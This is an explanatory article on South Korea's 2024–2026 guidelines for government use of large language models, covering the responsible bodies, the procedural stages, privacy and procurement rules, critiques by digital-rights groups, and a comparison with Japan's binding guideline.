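# South Korea's guidelines on hyperscale AI use in the public sector

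## The Committee and the first rules on chatbots in government, 2022 to early 2024

South Korea's guidelines on hyperscale AI in the public sector advise ministries, local governments and other public bodies on how to adopt large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. President Yoon Suk Yeol launched the Presidential Committee on the Digital Platform Government (the Committee) in 2022 to connect the state's data and services. The Committee issued the guidelines with related ministries in April 2024, and a second edition followed in April 2025. In June 2026 the Ministry of the Interior and Safety, which runs digital government, issued its own guide, tied to an amended law.

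All these texts address the difficulties a public office faces in using a language model. A private company usually built the model and may also run it, the office's files contain personal and confidential information, and the model's answers are sometimes wrong. Several Korean bodies already had authority over parts of this problem, and two of them separately issued the first rules in 2023.

### The technology in plain terms

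Hyperscale AI (초거대 AI) is the Korean policy term for very large models trained on vast data. The National Assembly Library's 2023 fact book *초거대 AI 한눈에 보기* ("Hyperscale AI at a Glance") puts the usual threshold at several hundred billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. It contrasts these models with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but could only play Go. A single hyperscale model can translate, summarise, search, converse and draft documents. These tasks make up much of the office work in government.

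In practice, "hyperscale AI" mostly means large language models. These are AI models trained on large amounts of text that produce text in answer to a prompt, the question or instruction a user types in. Koreans often use the two terms interchangeably, according to the National Assembly Library, or treat hyperscale AI as the broader term, since some large models also handle images and speech. Developers typically build one general model, then adapt it to particular jobs with further training, so an agency can offer a service without building a model from scratch.

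A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as if it were true. Suppose a resident asks a city's chatbot for the last day to apply for a childcare subsidy. The deadline in the city's notice is 31 March. The model's training text didn't include the notice but did include many sentences about deadlines, so the model gives a plausible date, 30 April, with no sign of doubt. The resident applies in mid-April and doesn't get the subsidy.

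The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds relevant documents, here the city's notice, and the model then answers from them. This makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. The search may find last year's notice, or the model may misstate the right one. Even a low error rate matters at the scale of government. Nearly 16.3 million people, about a third of the population, were using the state's existing chatbot assistant, Guppy, as of 2023, according to *Strengthening governance, investment, and skills for digital government*, part of a review of Korea by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). If a service of that size gave one user in a thousand a wrong deadline, about 16,000 people would be misinformed.

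### A committee above the ministries

"Digital platform government" was one of Yoon's ten main pledges in the 2022 presidential campaign. The plan was to connect all the state's data so that citizens could get services in one place and companies could build on what the government opened up. The obstacle was that ministries tended to work alone. *Korea's new innovation strategy*, a January 2023 article by the Committee's chairman, Koh Jean, described how most ministries had developed their own systems through their own affiliated organisations. Koh wrote that the tax and employment sites were excellent, but that the state as a whole had moved further from the one-stop service people wanted.

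In May 2022 both the science ministry and the interior ministry wanted to lead the digital platform government project, according to Kum and Boo in *Digital Platform Government, Which Ministry Will Take Charge?*. Ahn Cheol-soo, who chaired the presidential transition committee, had proposed the science minister as the "control tower", but the interior ministry was responsible for e-government and managed public data. Wi Jeong-hyun, a dean at Chung-Ang University, thought the science ministry should lead but feared that the interior ministry would then be slow to link up data. Koh, then head of the transition's task force on the subject, had already promised a committee directly under the president, Bu reported in *A Presidential Committee to Implement a Digital Platform Government*. An advantage of such a committee was that neither ministry would have to give way to the other.

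Yoon launched the Committee on 2 September 2022 with 23 members. Nineteen, including Koh, came from outside government. The other four were the ministers of finance, science and the interior and the chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission (the privacy commission), who sat by virtue of their office. The private members served two-year terms and worked in six subcommittees, which Cha listed with their members in *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*. Ha Jung-woo, head of an AI laboratory at the internet company Naver, chaired the subcommittee on AI and data, whose members included an executive of the telecoms company KT. Both companies' groups would be supplying models to public agencies within about a year. The Committee thus had people with first-hand knowledge of the technology, some of whom worked for firms with an interest in selling it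 to the state. A professor of information security chaired the subcommittee on information protection, and its members included the secretary general of a consumer federation.

The Committee was legally an advisory body, and how much power it had is less clear. At the launch, Ryu Jemyung, who headed the team that prepared it, relayed Yoon's message that it was more than advisory in practice and that members should tell him directly about any barriers. Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today* reports that Koh said it would plan, coordinate and evaluate major projects and report to the Cabinet every quarter. These functions would let it steer projects, but the ministries still ran the services and requested the funding, so its main means of persuading them was probably its access to the president. Its guidance would influence agencies largely to the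 extent that the ministries supported it.

### Who was in charge of what

The interior ministry had the strongest legal mandate. The Government Organisation Act makes it the lead body for digital government, and the Electronic Government Act of 2001 defines that role. According to the OECD, a 2007 amendment required public bodies to consult the ministry before starting digital projects, and a 2021 amendment required the ministry to oversee and support their use of AI and big data. The ministry also approves digital projects across central government.

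The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) handles the supply side, which includes networks, research, and the technology industry. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) gives both ministries technical support. In April 2023, NIA published an early report by Yun Chang-hee on how the public sector might adopt hyperscale AI. The National Assembly Library drew on that report for its own account of the technology.

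The National Intelligence Service (NIS), which had no seat on the Committee, sets the security rules for public bodies' information systems. Its role owes much to the threat of attack from North Korea, against which the state keeps critical systems isolated or tightly compartmentalised. The OECD observes that this caution has slowed the adoption of some cloud services. It was bound to affect chatbots too, since the best-known ones ran on their makers' servers and users reached them over the open internet.

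The privacy commission enforces the Personal Information Protection Act, which applies as soon as an official pastes a citizen's complaint, with the person's name and address, into a chatbot prompt.

An agency planning a chatbot for the public in 2023 might have had to satisfy the interior ministry on the project itself, the NIS on network design and the privacy commission on data, perhaps while using money from a science ministry programme. The OECD found the overall arrangement mature but saw room to streamline coordination among bodies with overlapping mandates.

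### Two documents of 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million monthly users within two months. The National Assembly Library counted 551 mentions of hyperscale AI, generative AI and ChatGPT in news reports, social media, blogs and forums in the first three quarters of 2022, and 409,336 in the same period of 2023. Discussions of legal issues often mentioned copyright and personal information.

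Public bodies began considering how to use chatbots before they received instructions. In May 2023, *AI 기술의 공공서비스 활용 방안* (Shin, 2023), a brief for the municipal development corporation of Gwacheon, near Seoul, sorted the possible uses of ChatGPT at work into finding information, handling language and doing computing tasks, and recommended hands-on training for staff. Han (2023), who works at a regional research institute in Gwangju, reported in *챗GPT 활용 스마트 행정* that by August local governments were actively preparing to use language models in administration. Han recommended starting with pilots in policy areas where the technology was easy to apply and likely to have a large effect, then checking and sharing the results before going further.

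The general rules on AI ethics gave these offices little practical guidance. The science ministry's 2020 national standards, which are voluntary and apply to everyone, set out three principles (human dignity, the public interest and fitness for purpose) and ten requirements, such as privacy and accountability. They do not specify whether an official should put a draft press release through ChatGPT.

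The NIS issued security guidelines on generative AI in June 2023. *Korea's spy agency to release security guidelines on ChatGPT* (Jung, 2023) reported earlier that month that they were on the way, and noted that Italy had banned ChatGPT and lifted the ban once OpenAI made changes to satisfy regulators. The guidelines cover the threats generative AI poses, how staff should use public chatbots, and safeguards for agencies that build their own systems. For these agencies, the NIS distinguished between calling an outside company's model, bringing a private model into the agency, and building one from scratch.

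The distinction makes sense because the data travels differently in each case. When an agency's software calls an outside model, every question and any attached document leaves the government's network, and the agency depends on the company's promises about how it will handle them. A model installed on the agency's own machines keeps the text inside, but the agency has to pay for the hardware, keep the software up to date and control who has access. Training its own model gives an agency the most control but costs the most, and the model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data, including personal details. Staff who use a public chatbot in a browser also send text outside the network and depend on the company's promises, but the agency may have no contract with the company.

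The interior ministry's document, also from 2023, was a handbook for individual officials. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, another chapter of the same review, calls it the *Civil Servants' Guide to the Safe Use of ChatGPT*. The guide opens with the history of the technology behind ChatGPT and summarises the benefits and limitations for civil-service work. The worked examples with sample prompts are probably the most useful part for a beginner. They cover looking up information, drafting and translating, writing code and using programs such as Excel.

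NIA and the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, also published an ethics guidebook on generative AI that year, with advice on copyright, misinformation and users' rights. The OECD describes Korea's policies for the safe use of AI in the public sector as non-binding.

An agency that wants to run a service needs more than a user handbook and a set of security rules. It also has to decide which tasks suit a language model, how to buy one, and who checks the answers before citizens rely on them. Some agencies were already at that stage. In 2023 the government's participatory budgeting scheme supported a mobile counselling application that used GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT.

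### Money first, guidelines to follow

Meanwhile, the government was encouraging agencies to use hyperscale AI. In 2023 the Committee and the science ministry started a project to help public bodies and smaller firms use models from private Korean companies. Baek reports in *Naver, KT, Maum AI to help state-run agencies, SMEs use AI services* that four companies (Naver Cloud, KT, VAIV Company and Maum AI) would provide their platforms to 44 public agencies and 81 small and medium-sized firms, along with consulting and training. Agencies would explore how to use the models for tasks such as summarising and drafting documents. The planned services included an assistant for call-centre staff who handle complaints and a tool for urban railway managers.

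The project's sponsors were open about its industrial purpose. Uhm Yul, the science ministry official in charge of AI policy, spoke of applying AI in the public sector and expanding the domestic AI industry in the same sentence. The government also planned to foster the market by encouraging agencies to buy or subscribe to AI services. The project could still benefit the agencies, but its advice reached them together with the products of four particular suppliers. An agency unsure whether it needed a language model at all would have had reason to want guidance from someone else.

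On 4 September 2023, at a press conference for its first anniversary, the Committee presented a 2024 budget of 926.2 billion won for the digital platform government, more than double the year before. Asia Economy's *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation* reported that the budget followed a review of projects worth 1.4 trillion won that 20 ministries had requested, and that the National Assembly had yet to approve it. The total included 11 billion won in new money for services based on private companies' hyperscale models, and the plan was to develop 100 such services.

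That is a little over 1 per cent of the budget, or an average of 110 million won per service. Sums of that size are far better suited to building modest applications on an existing model than to training new models. Spreading the money over 100 services also meant that many offices with little experience of language models would be specifying, buying and supervising one at about the same time. If each office had to resolve the security, privacy and accuracy questions alone, the answers would probably have varied a good deal.

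Koh promised at the same press conference that the Committee would "soon" prepare and distribute "technical and operational guidelines" for the effective and proper use of hyperscale AI in the public sector. The first edition came out seven months later.

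## The first edition of April 2024

At a general meeting on 17 April 2024, the Committee presented six policy initiatives, including a plan to spread AI through the public sector. Under the plan, the government would support more hyperscale AI projects and publicise the successes. It would distribute the guidelines Koh had promised the previous September and offer training to officials who worked with AI. It would also prepare AI infrastructure for its own exclusive use, starting by drawing up a roadmap and choosing pilot applications. The guidelines were part of this drive for adoption, and most of their procedure concerns how to get a service running.

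The Committee published the first edition jointly with NIA. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe and assess its principles and stages in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a report produced by two digital-rights groups, the Institute for Digital Rights and the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet. Chang, Lee and colleagues want stricter regulation of AI in government, and their criticisms reflect that position, but their description of the procedure is straightforward.

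The first edition gave standards and a procedure to public institutions that were adopting or using hyperscale AI. It wasn't law, so skipping a stage did not in itself break a rule. Its contents are recommendations, except where a statute or another body's binding rules already cover the same matter.

It was still the first official guidance of its kind. In April 2021 the interior ministry had released a draft practitioner's guide to AI in the public sector for comment, but had not finalized it by the end of 2024. When Chang and colleagues asked why, the ministry replied that it was working on a wider strategy and would write the necessary guidelines to go with it.

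### Five principles, with private technology first

The first principle is that agencies should make timely use of the most advanced technology from the private sector. The second is that they should change their procedures and working culture at the same time. The third is to break down the barriers between departments, which Koh had complained about in the ministries since before the Committee existed. The fourth is to ensure national security and protect citizens' rights. The fifth is a recommendation to comply with the science ministry's AI ethics standards of 2020, which are also voluntary.

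NIA understood the first principle as a clear preference for private services. Thian reports in *GovMesh Digest* that NIA executive Yoo Jae-sin, speaking in Singapore in March 2025, said the principles call on agencies to prioritize private companies' cloud and AI services and to promote collaboration between the public and private sectors.

The word "timely" suggests that the main reason for preferring commercial models was speed. An agency that commissioned its own model would have to get a budget, hold a tender and wait for the work, and by then companies would probably be selling something better. Few agencies could have afforded it anyway, and the preference also suited the government's industrial policy. But an agency that rents a model has to accept the supplier's prices and updates, and it may not be able to find out why the model gave a particular answer.

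The choice of private technology was also narrower than the principle implies. Yoo told the audience in Singapore that the NIS's guidelines allowed government departments to use only South Korean language models and AI platforms, a restriction that isn't among the first edition's five principles. Yoo also described a chatbot powered by ChatGPT that public transport companies could use to train new employees, so the restriction may not have applied to every kind of public body.

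### Six stages

The procedure starts once an agency has a task in mind, and has six stages:

1. Assess the security level of the data.
2. Choose the cloud infrastructure.
3. Decide how to train or adapt the model, if at all.
4. Choose between buying a service and holding a tender.
5. Set targets for the service, such as accuracy, response time and availability.
6. Maintain and operate it.

Putting data first is sensible because the data's grade limits the choice of infrastructure, which in turn limits the choice of models. An agency that picks a product first may discover that it can't use the product with the files it had in mind.

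The second stage is a choice between what Chang and colleagues translate as private and public cloud. In the computing industry, a private cloud serves a single organisation and a public cloud serves many customers, but in discussions of Korean government, a "private" cloud is often one that a private company runs. Under either meaning, the agency has to establish who controls the machines and who else uses them.

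At the third stage, an agency can use a general-purpose language model as it is or train it further. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as a department's past replies to complaints, so that the model picks up the department's vocabulary and style. This changes the model's parameters, and information trained into them is hard to remove. RAG does not change the parameters, so an official can correct a mistake in a document by replacing the file. Rules that change every year are therefore usually better kept in documents than trained into the model.

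The targets in the fifth stage make it possible to check whether a supplier has delivered a good service. An availability target of 99.5 per cent, for example, allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. Availability and response time are easy to measure automatically, but accuracy is harder because someone has to decide which answers are correct.

The interior ministry's 2021 draft had put an AI ethics review in the planning stage and, for the operating stage, recommended monitoring for malfunctions and planning to retrain the model. The first edition instead discusses the risks of generative AI among its preliminary considerations. Chang and colleagues point out that it doesn't explicitly build these risks into the six stages or explain in detail how to identify and reduce particular ones. An agency could therefore complete every stage without recording the risks of its own service.

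### Data and personal information

The first edition recommends that agencies assess the security level of their data, but the security rules came from the NIS, whose June 2023 guidelines listed seven major risks of generative AI. The interior ministry's 2023 handbook had a simpler rule for staff who used a public chatbot on their own: don't enter confidential information, personal data or matters on which the government hasn't yet decided. That rule works for individual users but is less help to an agency whose planned service has to handle personal data.

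The Personal Information Protection Act applied regardless of what the first edition recommended. In July 2024, the privacy commission interpreted the Act in non-binding guidelines on using publicly available personal data to develop AI. According to the OECD, these guidelines treat training a model as processing personal data, so the Act's obligations apply to it. A developer who relies on a legitimate interest has to show that the interest exists and that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and then weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned.

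The commission considered offering a service riskier than training the model, because a user may write a prompt to extract personal details the model has memorised. Its suggested remedies included removing duplicates from the training data, which makes memorisation less likely, and filtering both prompts and answers.

Those guidelines cover material that is already public, such as pages collected from the web, but not an agency's own case files. When the OECD reviewed Korea's digital government, the commission was still developing advice for public institutions on personal data in AI systems. Sensitive, undisclosed data could also be used to develop AI in a "data safe zone", a secure area that the science minister or the head of another central agency can designate for analysing such data.

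### False answers and human review

The first edition includes accuracy as a service target, which is useful because a number can go into a contract. But someone has to choose the number and the test. The interior ministry's 2021 draft had already noted that agencies found it difficult to select suppliers and inspect finished projects because there were no common standards for evaluating AI performance. Without a common test, two companies can each promise 95 per cent accuracy and mean different things. The 2023 handbook told officials to check the facts in ChatGPT's responses. Officials have no time to do that when a chatbot answers the public directly, so its answers have to be checked before launch or in samples afterwards.

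None of the six stages is a human review of the model's answers or assigns responsibility for wrong ones. Some limits come from statutes. The General Act on Public Administration allows fully automated systems, including those that use AI, to issue administrative dispositions (official decisions with legal effect on someone, such as granting or refusing a permit). It excludes decisions where the authority has discretion. According to an official commentary on the Act, automatic dispositions also need specific legal grounds. By late 2024, Chang and colleagues could find only one law that provided them, a special act on imported food safety.

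The Personal Information Protection Act also gives people the right to refuse a fully automated decision, or demand an explanation of it, if it uses personal information and significantly affects their rights or obligations. This right doesn't cover automatic dispositions under the General Act, reportedly because people can already contest those through ordinary administrative procedure and the courts.

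Both provisions concern fully automated systems, but in most office uses of a language model, the model summarises a file or drafts a reply and an official signs it. The official is then the obvious person to answer for the decision, but may have read only the summary. Practical guidance would help on how carefully the official has to check the model's work, and a stage for human review would have been the natural place for it.

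The interior ministry also had guidelines on "intelligent" electronic government services, under the Electronic Government Act. Agencies should give the public prior notice and "strive" to guarantee people's rights to refuse the service, object and demand an explanation, so their duty is only to try to guarantee these rights. The guidelines cover only electronic government services, so they don't apply to a tool that officials use among themselves, even if it influences decisions about citizens.

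### Budgets and contracts

According to the OECD, agencies paid for AI projects mainly from their general budgets and the Information and Communication Promotion Fund, a central fund for digital projects with no share reserved for AI. Whichever source an agency uses, it has to budget for more than the first year. If the supplier charges by use, costs rise as use grows. Someone also has to keep the documents the service draws on up to date.

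In the fourth stage, an agency chooses between buying an existing service and procuring one through bidding. Korea has a special purchasing route for cloud-based services, in which a committee reviews digital services in advance and registers those that pass. An agency can then buy a registered service without an open tender, either by negotiating a contract directly with the supplier or by ordering from a catalogue.

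This route is quick and suits small offices, which may have no one who can write a technical specification. It also fits the first edition's preference for private technology. But the review takes place before any particular agency considers the service, so it can't show how well the service will answer that agency's questions. The agency still has to test the service on its own material, preferably before signing a contract.

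A tender lets an agency describe what it needs and compare offers, but it takes longer than buying from a catalogue. Drafting the request for proposals takes a lot of work, though the government has an AI tool for this that the OECD reports cut preparation time by 70 per cent. A tender is probably worth the effort when a service has to connect to an agency's internal databases or use sensitive records, because a catalogue product is unlikely to fit.

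Public bodies had already been buying AI for years. The Software Policy and Research Institute, whose study Chang and colleagues summarise, counted 3,870 contracts between 2013 and 2022, and chatbot projects rose from 3 in 2016 to 161 in 2022. Local governments signed 23.5 per cent of the contracts but accounted for only 11.7 per cent of the value, so their average contract was about half the overall average. The institute found that many local governments adopted AI sporadically, on limited budgets and without systematic planning. Chang and colleagues want specialised procurement guidelines for AI, like those the British government issued in 2020. The first edition's choice between purchase and tender is a start, but an office also needs to know what to ask a supplier and what to put in the contract.

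### An illustration: a welfare chatbot for a city

Suppose a city office wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about welfare benefits. The case and its figures are invented, but Busan already had a welfare chatbot.

In the first stage, the office has to decide what the chatbot will do. A chatbot that only explains who can apply for a benefit, when and with what documents needs only notices the city has already published, while one that tells a particular resident whether she qualifies needs her income, her household and perhaps her health records. The office chooses the first version. Residents will type in personal details anyway ("I'm 67, my husband has dementia and we live on his pension"), so the office can't treat the prompts as public information just because the notices are public. It has to agree with the supplier on whether to store the prompts, for how long and who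 may read them.

Once the data is graded, the second and third stages are fairly easy. The office chooses a general-purpose model on a company's cloud, subject to the NIS's rules, and uses RAG to answer from the city's notices. It has no reason to fine-tune the model. At the fourth stage, it looks for a registered service to buy because its needs are ordinary and its budget is small.

At the fifth stage, the office has to start making its own rules. It sets an accuracy target of 95 per cent and tests the chatbot on 200 questions, of which it answers 10 wrongly. This meets the target, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent, or between 8 and 27 wrong answers a day if the chatbot gets 300 questions. Some errors also do more harm than others. A resident given the wrong opening hours wastes a trip, but one wrongly told that she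 doesn't qualify may never apply, and she won't complain because she won't know about the mistake. An accuracy percentage counts the two errors equally. The office would do better to set a separate, stricter target for questions about eligibility, or to have the chatbot pass them to a caseworker.

The chatbot also needs maintenance. Benefit rules change, often in January, and it will keep quoting last year's notice until someone replaces it. The sixth stage is a reminder to plan for this, but the office has to name the person responsible for updates. It also has to decide how often a caseworker should check a sample of the answers, and what to do for a resident who missed a deadline because of a wrong one.

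By statute, the chatbot can explain the rules but can't reject an application on its own unless a law provides for that, and it can't do so at all where the decision involves discretion. Because it's a public electronic service, the interior ministry's guidelines on notice and objection apply. Under the Framework Act on Intelligence Informatization, providers should also try to improve access for elderly and disabled people, who are likely to be among the main users of a welfare chatbot. If the office gave the same model to its caseworkers instead, the guidelines on notice and objection wouldn't apply, although the model might then have more influence on who receives a benefit.

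Some of the services the government chose to support were more sensitive than this one. On 15 July 2024 the Committee and the science ministry announced eight public-service projects using hyperscale AI. They included tools for labour inspectors and patent examiners and a service for young farmers, but also communication support for people with disabilities and a system to detect slow learners early. An error in that last system could lead a school to label a child wrongly or overlook one who needs help.

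## The second edition of April 2025 and how the guidance was judged

The Committee published the second edition, version 2.0, on 16 April 2025, a year after the first. According to MLex's *South Korea issues updated guidelines on public-sector use of AI* (2025), a summary of the official announcement, the new edition advises public institutions to avoid the "reckless introduction" of AI and to choose tasks with strategic goals in mind, such as solving social problems, improving public services and making their own work more efficient. It also includes the latest information on how major countries were introducing AI in government, with successful cases from Singapore, the United Kingdom and France.

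The warning shifts the emphasis from the first edition, whose leading principle was to make timely use of the best private technology. That principle could encourage an agency to buy a model before it had a use for one. The national AI strategy of 2024 gave agencies another reason to hurry. According to the OECD, it aimed for 95 per cent adoption in the public sector by 2030, and an agency can help meet that target by adopting a chatbot nobody needs. Officials who doubt a project can cite the warning, but it is less likely to restrain the project's supporters, who are unlikely to think their own plans reckless.

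The strategic goals are most helpful for comparing tasks. Suppose a county can afford either a chatbot for its website or a tool that summarises complaint files for its staff. The chatbot is meant to improve a public service, so the county should ask whether residents would get correct answers sooner than they do by telephone. The summariser is meant to save time, so the county should estimate the hours saved and subtract the time officials spend checking the summaries. If the website gets only twenty questions a day, the summariser is probably the better choice. But the goals rule out few projects, because almost any project serves one of them.

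Korea came first in the AI section of the OECD's 2023 Digital Government Index, with 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53, while France came second and the United Kingdom fourth. The index gives much of its weight to preparation, such as strategies and oversight bodies, so Korea may still find services worth copying in the two lower-ranked countries. Both also publish records of the algorithms their governments use, and Korea has no complete equivalent.

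### Personal data that is already public

The privacy commission's July 2024 guidelines define publicly available personal data broadly, to include what people disclose about themselves, what appears in the media and what is published by law. According to the OECD, the guidelines' three-part test for a legitimate interest, which interprets Article 15(1)(6) of the Personal Information Protection Act, also applies to public-sector developers.

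A city that wants to train a model on ten years of posts from its public complaints board must first identify a legitimate interest, which may be social or commercial. Quicker replies to residents would probably qualify. It must then show that using the posts is necessary and proportionate, which would be hard for names and telephone numbers that add nothing to the model. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the residents' rights. Someone who complained about a neighbour in 2016 knew the post was public but had little reason to expect a chatbot to repeat it. The balance favours the city only if the harm to such people is minimal or the city has effectively reduced it.

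The commission suggested several technical safeguards in addition to filtering and removing duplicates. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single person's data has much influence on the model. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular data from a model already trained on it. The commission also recommended red-teaming, in which testers try to extract personal details from the model.

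An agency that rents a model can't do most of this itself, because the supplier has already trained the model. Its main protection is the contract, and the commission recommended contractual safeguards and monitoring for models that users access through a supplier's interface. An agency should ask which safeguards the supplier applied and get the answer in writing.

### DeepSeek and the preference for Korean models

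In early 2025, the low-cost models of the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed the Korean government, partly because of security concerns. The NIS warned of risks in DeepSeek's model, and later in 2025 it began a survey of all AI projects in central ministries, metropolitan governments and public institutions from 2023 to 2027. The OECD reports that the survey includes planned projects and local research, and that its findings will inform updates to the national AI security guidelines.

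The survey also addressed a gap in the government's knowledge, since Chang and colleagues had found that neither the science ministry nor the interior ministry had comprehensively surveyed AI in the public sector. If the NIS completed its survey, an intelligence agency would hold the first reasonably full list of government AI projects. The list would help the state find insecure systems, but unless the NIS published it, residents couldn't use it to find out whether AI had played a part in their benefit claims.

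The other reason was competition. In February 2025, the science minister submitted a plan to the National AI Committee, a presidential body. The plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), described the "DeepSeek storm" as the start of a new phase in the global AI race. It proposed more computing power, a world-class Korean model and support for skilled researchers. According to the plan, Korean technology was still more than a year behind that of the United States.

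That admission bears on the restriction to Korean models that NIA's Yoo Jae-sin described in Singapore a month later. The restriction is compatible with a preference for private services. In the arrangement Yoo described, as Thian reports, the state provides the premises, private cloud companies run their services there, and departments pay for what they use. But the first edition told agencies to use the most advanced private technology, and by the government's estimate, the most advanced models weren't Korean.

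There is a reasonable case for accepting weaker models. If a domestic company runs the model on government premises, Korean authorities can inspect the system and enforce the contract, and a foreign government can't easily cut off the service. A model a year behind the best may be good enough to summarise a routine document. The disadvantage is greater in work where mistakes are hard to spot, such as legal research.

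Thian's report doesn't identify the NIS guidelines behind the restriction, but the restriction probably didn't cover the whole public sector. In the same month as Yoo's talk, Gwangju began paying for 165 staff in 53 departments to use ChatGPT and other foreign services, including the search tool Perplexity and the image generator Midjourney, according to a July 2025 article in the *Jeonnam Ilbo*, a regional newspaper. North Gyeongsang Province had been using a ChatGPT-based assistant to draft press releases and project proposals since 2023. Perhaps the restriction covered only models inside central government's own systems, which would fit the shared platform Yoo described. The cities and provinces may also have interpreted the rules more loosely than NIA did.

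### Judgments of the guidelines themselves

Few assessments of the guidelines have been published. Chang and colleagues published the most detailed one on 15 February 2025, so it covers only the first edition. They called that edition a step forward but "somewhat introductory".

Besides the missing risk procedures, Chang and colleagues objected to the first edition's narrow scope. It covers only hyperscale AI, but many systems that can do serious harm use other techniques. One of their examples is a machine-learning system for detecting fraud in social service vouchers. A false accusation of fraud could hurt a claimant more than a chatbot's wrong answer about opening hours, yet the first edition has no procedure for officials buying a fraud detector. They wanted guidelines for every type of AI, with criteria for assessing the risks.

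They also wanted agencies to assess a system's effects on human rights before introducing it, and to involve the people it would affect or groups that could represent them. The National Human Rights Commission had recommended such assessments in 2022, and in May 2024, a month after the first edition, it released a tool for carrying them out voluntarily.

In January 2023, Yoon told government departments to actively use ChatGPT, and the interior ministry's handbook followed in May. As part of their criticism, Chang and colleagues questioned whether a president should have promoted a particular product before the government had settled its principles for adopting AI.

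The second edition's warning against reckless adoption partly addresses this last concern, since it asks agencies to think about their purpose first. It doesn't by itself meet the demand for risk assessment, because a welfare office can have a good reason to introduce a chatbot and still not know what to do when it misinforms someone.

The OECD describes the guidelines in one sentence, as providing procedures and case examples to help agencies integrate generative AI. That sentence appears in its review's section on skills and talent, next to the ChatGPT handbook, and the discussion of guardrails doesn't mention the guidelines. This placement suggests that the OECD saw them mainly as practical instruction for officials, but it isn't an evaluation. Yoo's presentation in Singapore was favourable, but NIA had co-published the first edition. None of these sources measured whether agencies that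 followed the guidelines had better or safer services than agencies that didn't.

### Judgments of government AI at large

There is more evidence about Korean government AI in general, but it can't show whether the guidelines worked. The OECD noted that the safety policies were non-binding and found that the government had no complete, up-to-date public register of its AI projects. The AI Hub website includes some examples, but agencies don't have to list their projects there.

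Chang and colleagues argued for a compulsory register of AI systems. They suggested recording each system's purpose, functions and developer. Citizens who dislike an agency's AI can't switch to another tax office or immigration service the way customers can switch companies. A register could also save money, because an office about to commission a chatbot could check whether others had already paid for one.

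In the OECD's 2024 survey of 13 Korean public institutions, eight used AI in internal operations and eight in public services and policy-making, but none used it for financial management, procurement or fraud prevention. With so few institutions, one different answer would change a share by almost 8 percentage points. The survey came before the second edition, and the OECD's report of it doesn't show how much staff used the systems or how well they worked.

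Lim, Kim and Ahn (2025) studied procurement records for the Software Policy and Research Institute in *2024년 공공부문 AI 도입현황 연구*. They identified 5,891 AI contracts between 2014 and 2023 and found that 243 of 401 public institutions had adopted AI. The contract total is higher than the 3,870 in the institute's previous study, partly because the new study searched for 100 AI-related keywords instead of eight. In the new data, annual contracts rose from 134 in 2014 to 1,033 in 2023. The data end before the first edition of the guidelines, so they are a baseline for judging the guidelines later.

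The study's interviews about 19 projects are more revealing, because they show problems that no guideline could solve alone. Central government bodies lacked AI specialists, and their goals were often vague or unrealistic. A one-year project usually lost about six months to internal procedures, bidding and contracting. Some institutions asked for money to retrain their models, but the finance ministry cut it from the maintenance budget. The first edition tells agencies to plan for maintenance, but an agency that did so could still lose the funding.

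Local government contracts were so small that only smaller firms could bid, and below a certain value the bidder had to be local, so offices outside the Seoul region struggled to find experienced developers. Some suppliers went bankrupt. Lim and colleagues recommended making more use of the special purchasing route for cloud services, especially for local governments, and named Naver's and KT's language models among the private services that could speed up adoption. The first edition already included service purchase as an option, so its advice on this point fitted the problem reasonably well.

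In October 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee gave the same diagnosis, that institutional rules were holding back government AI more than technology was (Han Jeong-ho, 2026, *국가AI전략위 "정부 AI 도입, 기술보다 제도가 발목*). The government planned to revise its budget, procurement and data rules.

### How officials in Gwangju used AI

The city of Gwangju began a survey open to all city staff on 27 March 2025. It found that 47.7 per cent of respondents used generative AI in their work, according to Asia Business Daily's *47.7% of Employees Apply Generative AI to Their Work*. Smart City Korea, which republished the city's announcement, adds that 94 per cent used ChatGPT and 70.8 per cent used AI mainly to write reports.

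More worryingly, 63.5 per cent of users relied on free services and another 8 per cent paid for their own subscriptions, while only 28.5 per cent used accounts supported by the city. About a third of all respondents were therefore doing city work on accounts the city didn't provide. The city probably has no contract with the company covering what these staff type in, and can't easily check it. Protection depends mainly on each official following the advice to leave out personal and confidential information. The published results don't show how many did, or how many checked the answers.

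The headline figure is a share of respondents, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Gwangju promotes itself as an AI city and was already subsidising subscriptions, so its staff may have used AI more than officials elsewhere. The survey also began before the second edition came out, so it can't show what that edition changed.

Among staff who didn't use AI, 64.7 per cent gave lack of experience as the main reason and 31.9 per cent saw no need for it. Training might lead many of the inexperienced to start using it. Park Young Min's *The Multilevel Effects of Organizational and Individual Readiness*, a separate survey of municipal officials, also linked generative AI use to readiness. Current use was more strongly linked to how ready officials thought their organisation was, and the intention to use it in future to how ready they felt themselves. These are associations in officials'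 own answers, so they don't prove that better preparation causes more use.

### Binding rules in Japan and the case for advice

Japan issued a comparable guideline on 27 May 2025, six weeks after Korea's second edition, but gave it more force. The Japanese guideline is classed as "Normative", so ministries must comply with it as part of the rules for government information systems. Each ministry has a chief AI officer who oversees its use of generative AI and sets rules for staff. According to an October 2025 summary by Japan's Digital Agency, officials consult one checklist when writing specifications and another when drawing up contracts. Users and the officials who provide the system report problems to the chief AI officer, and an advisory board helps ministries with projects that may carry higher risks.

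The 2025 version of Japan's guideline covered systems that generate text and excluded those handling state secrets or sensitive security information. The Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026) announced the approval of version 2.0 on 12 June 2026, which covers more kinds of generative AI. Japanese officials know whom to tell when a chatbot malfunctions, but the rules alone can't establish whether chatbots malfunction less often as a result.

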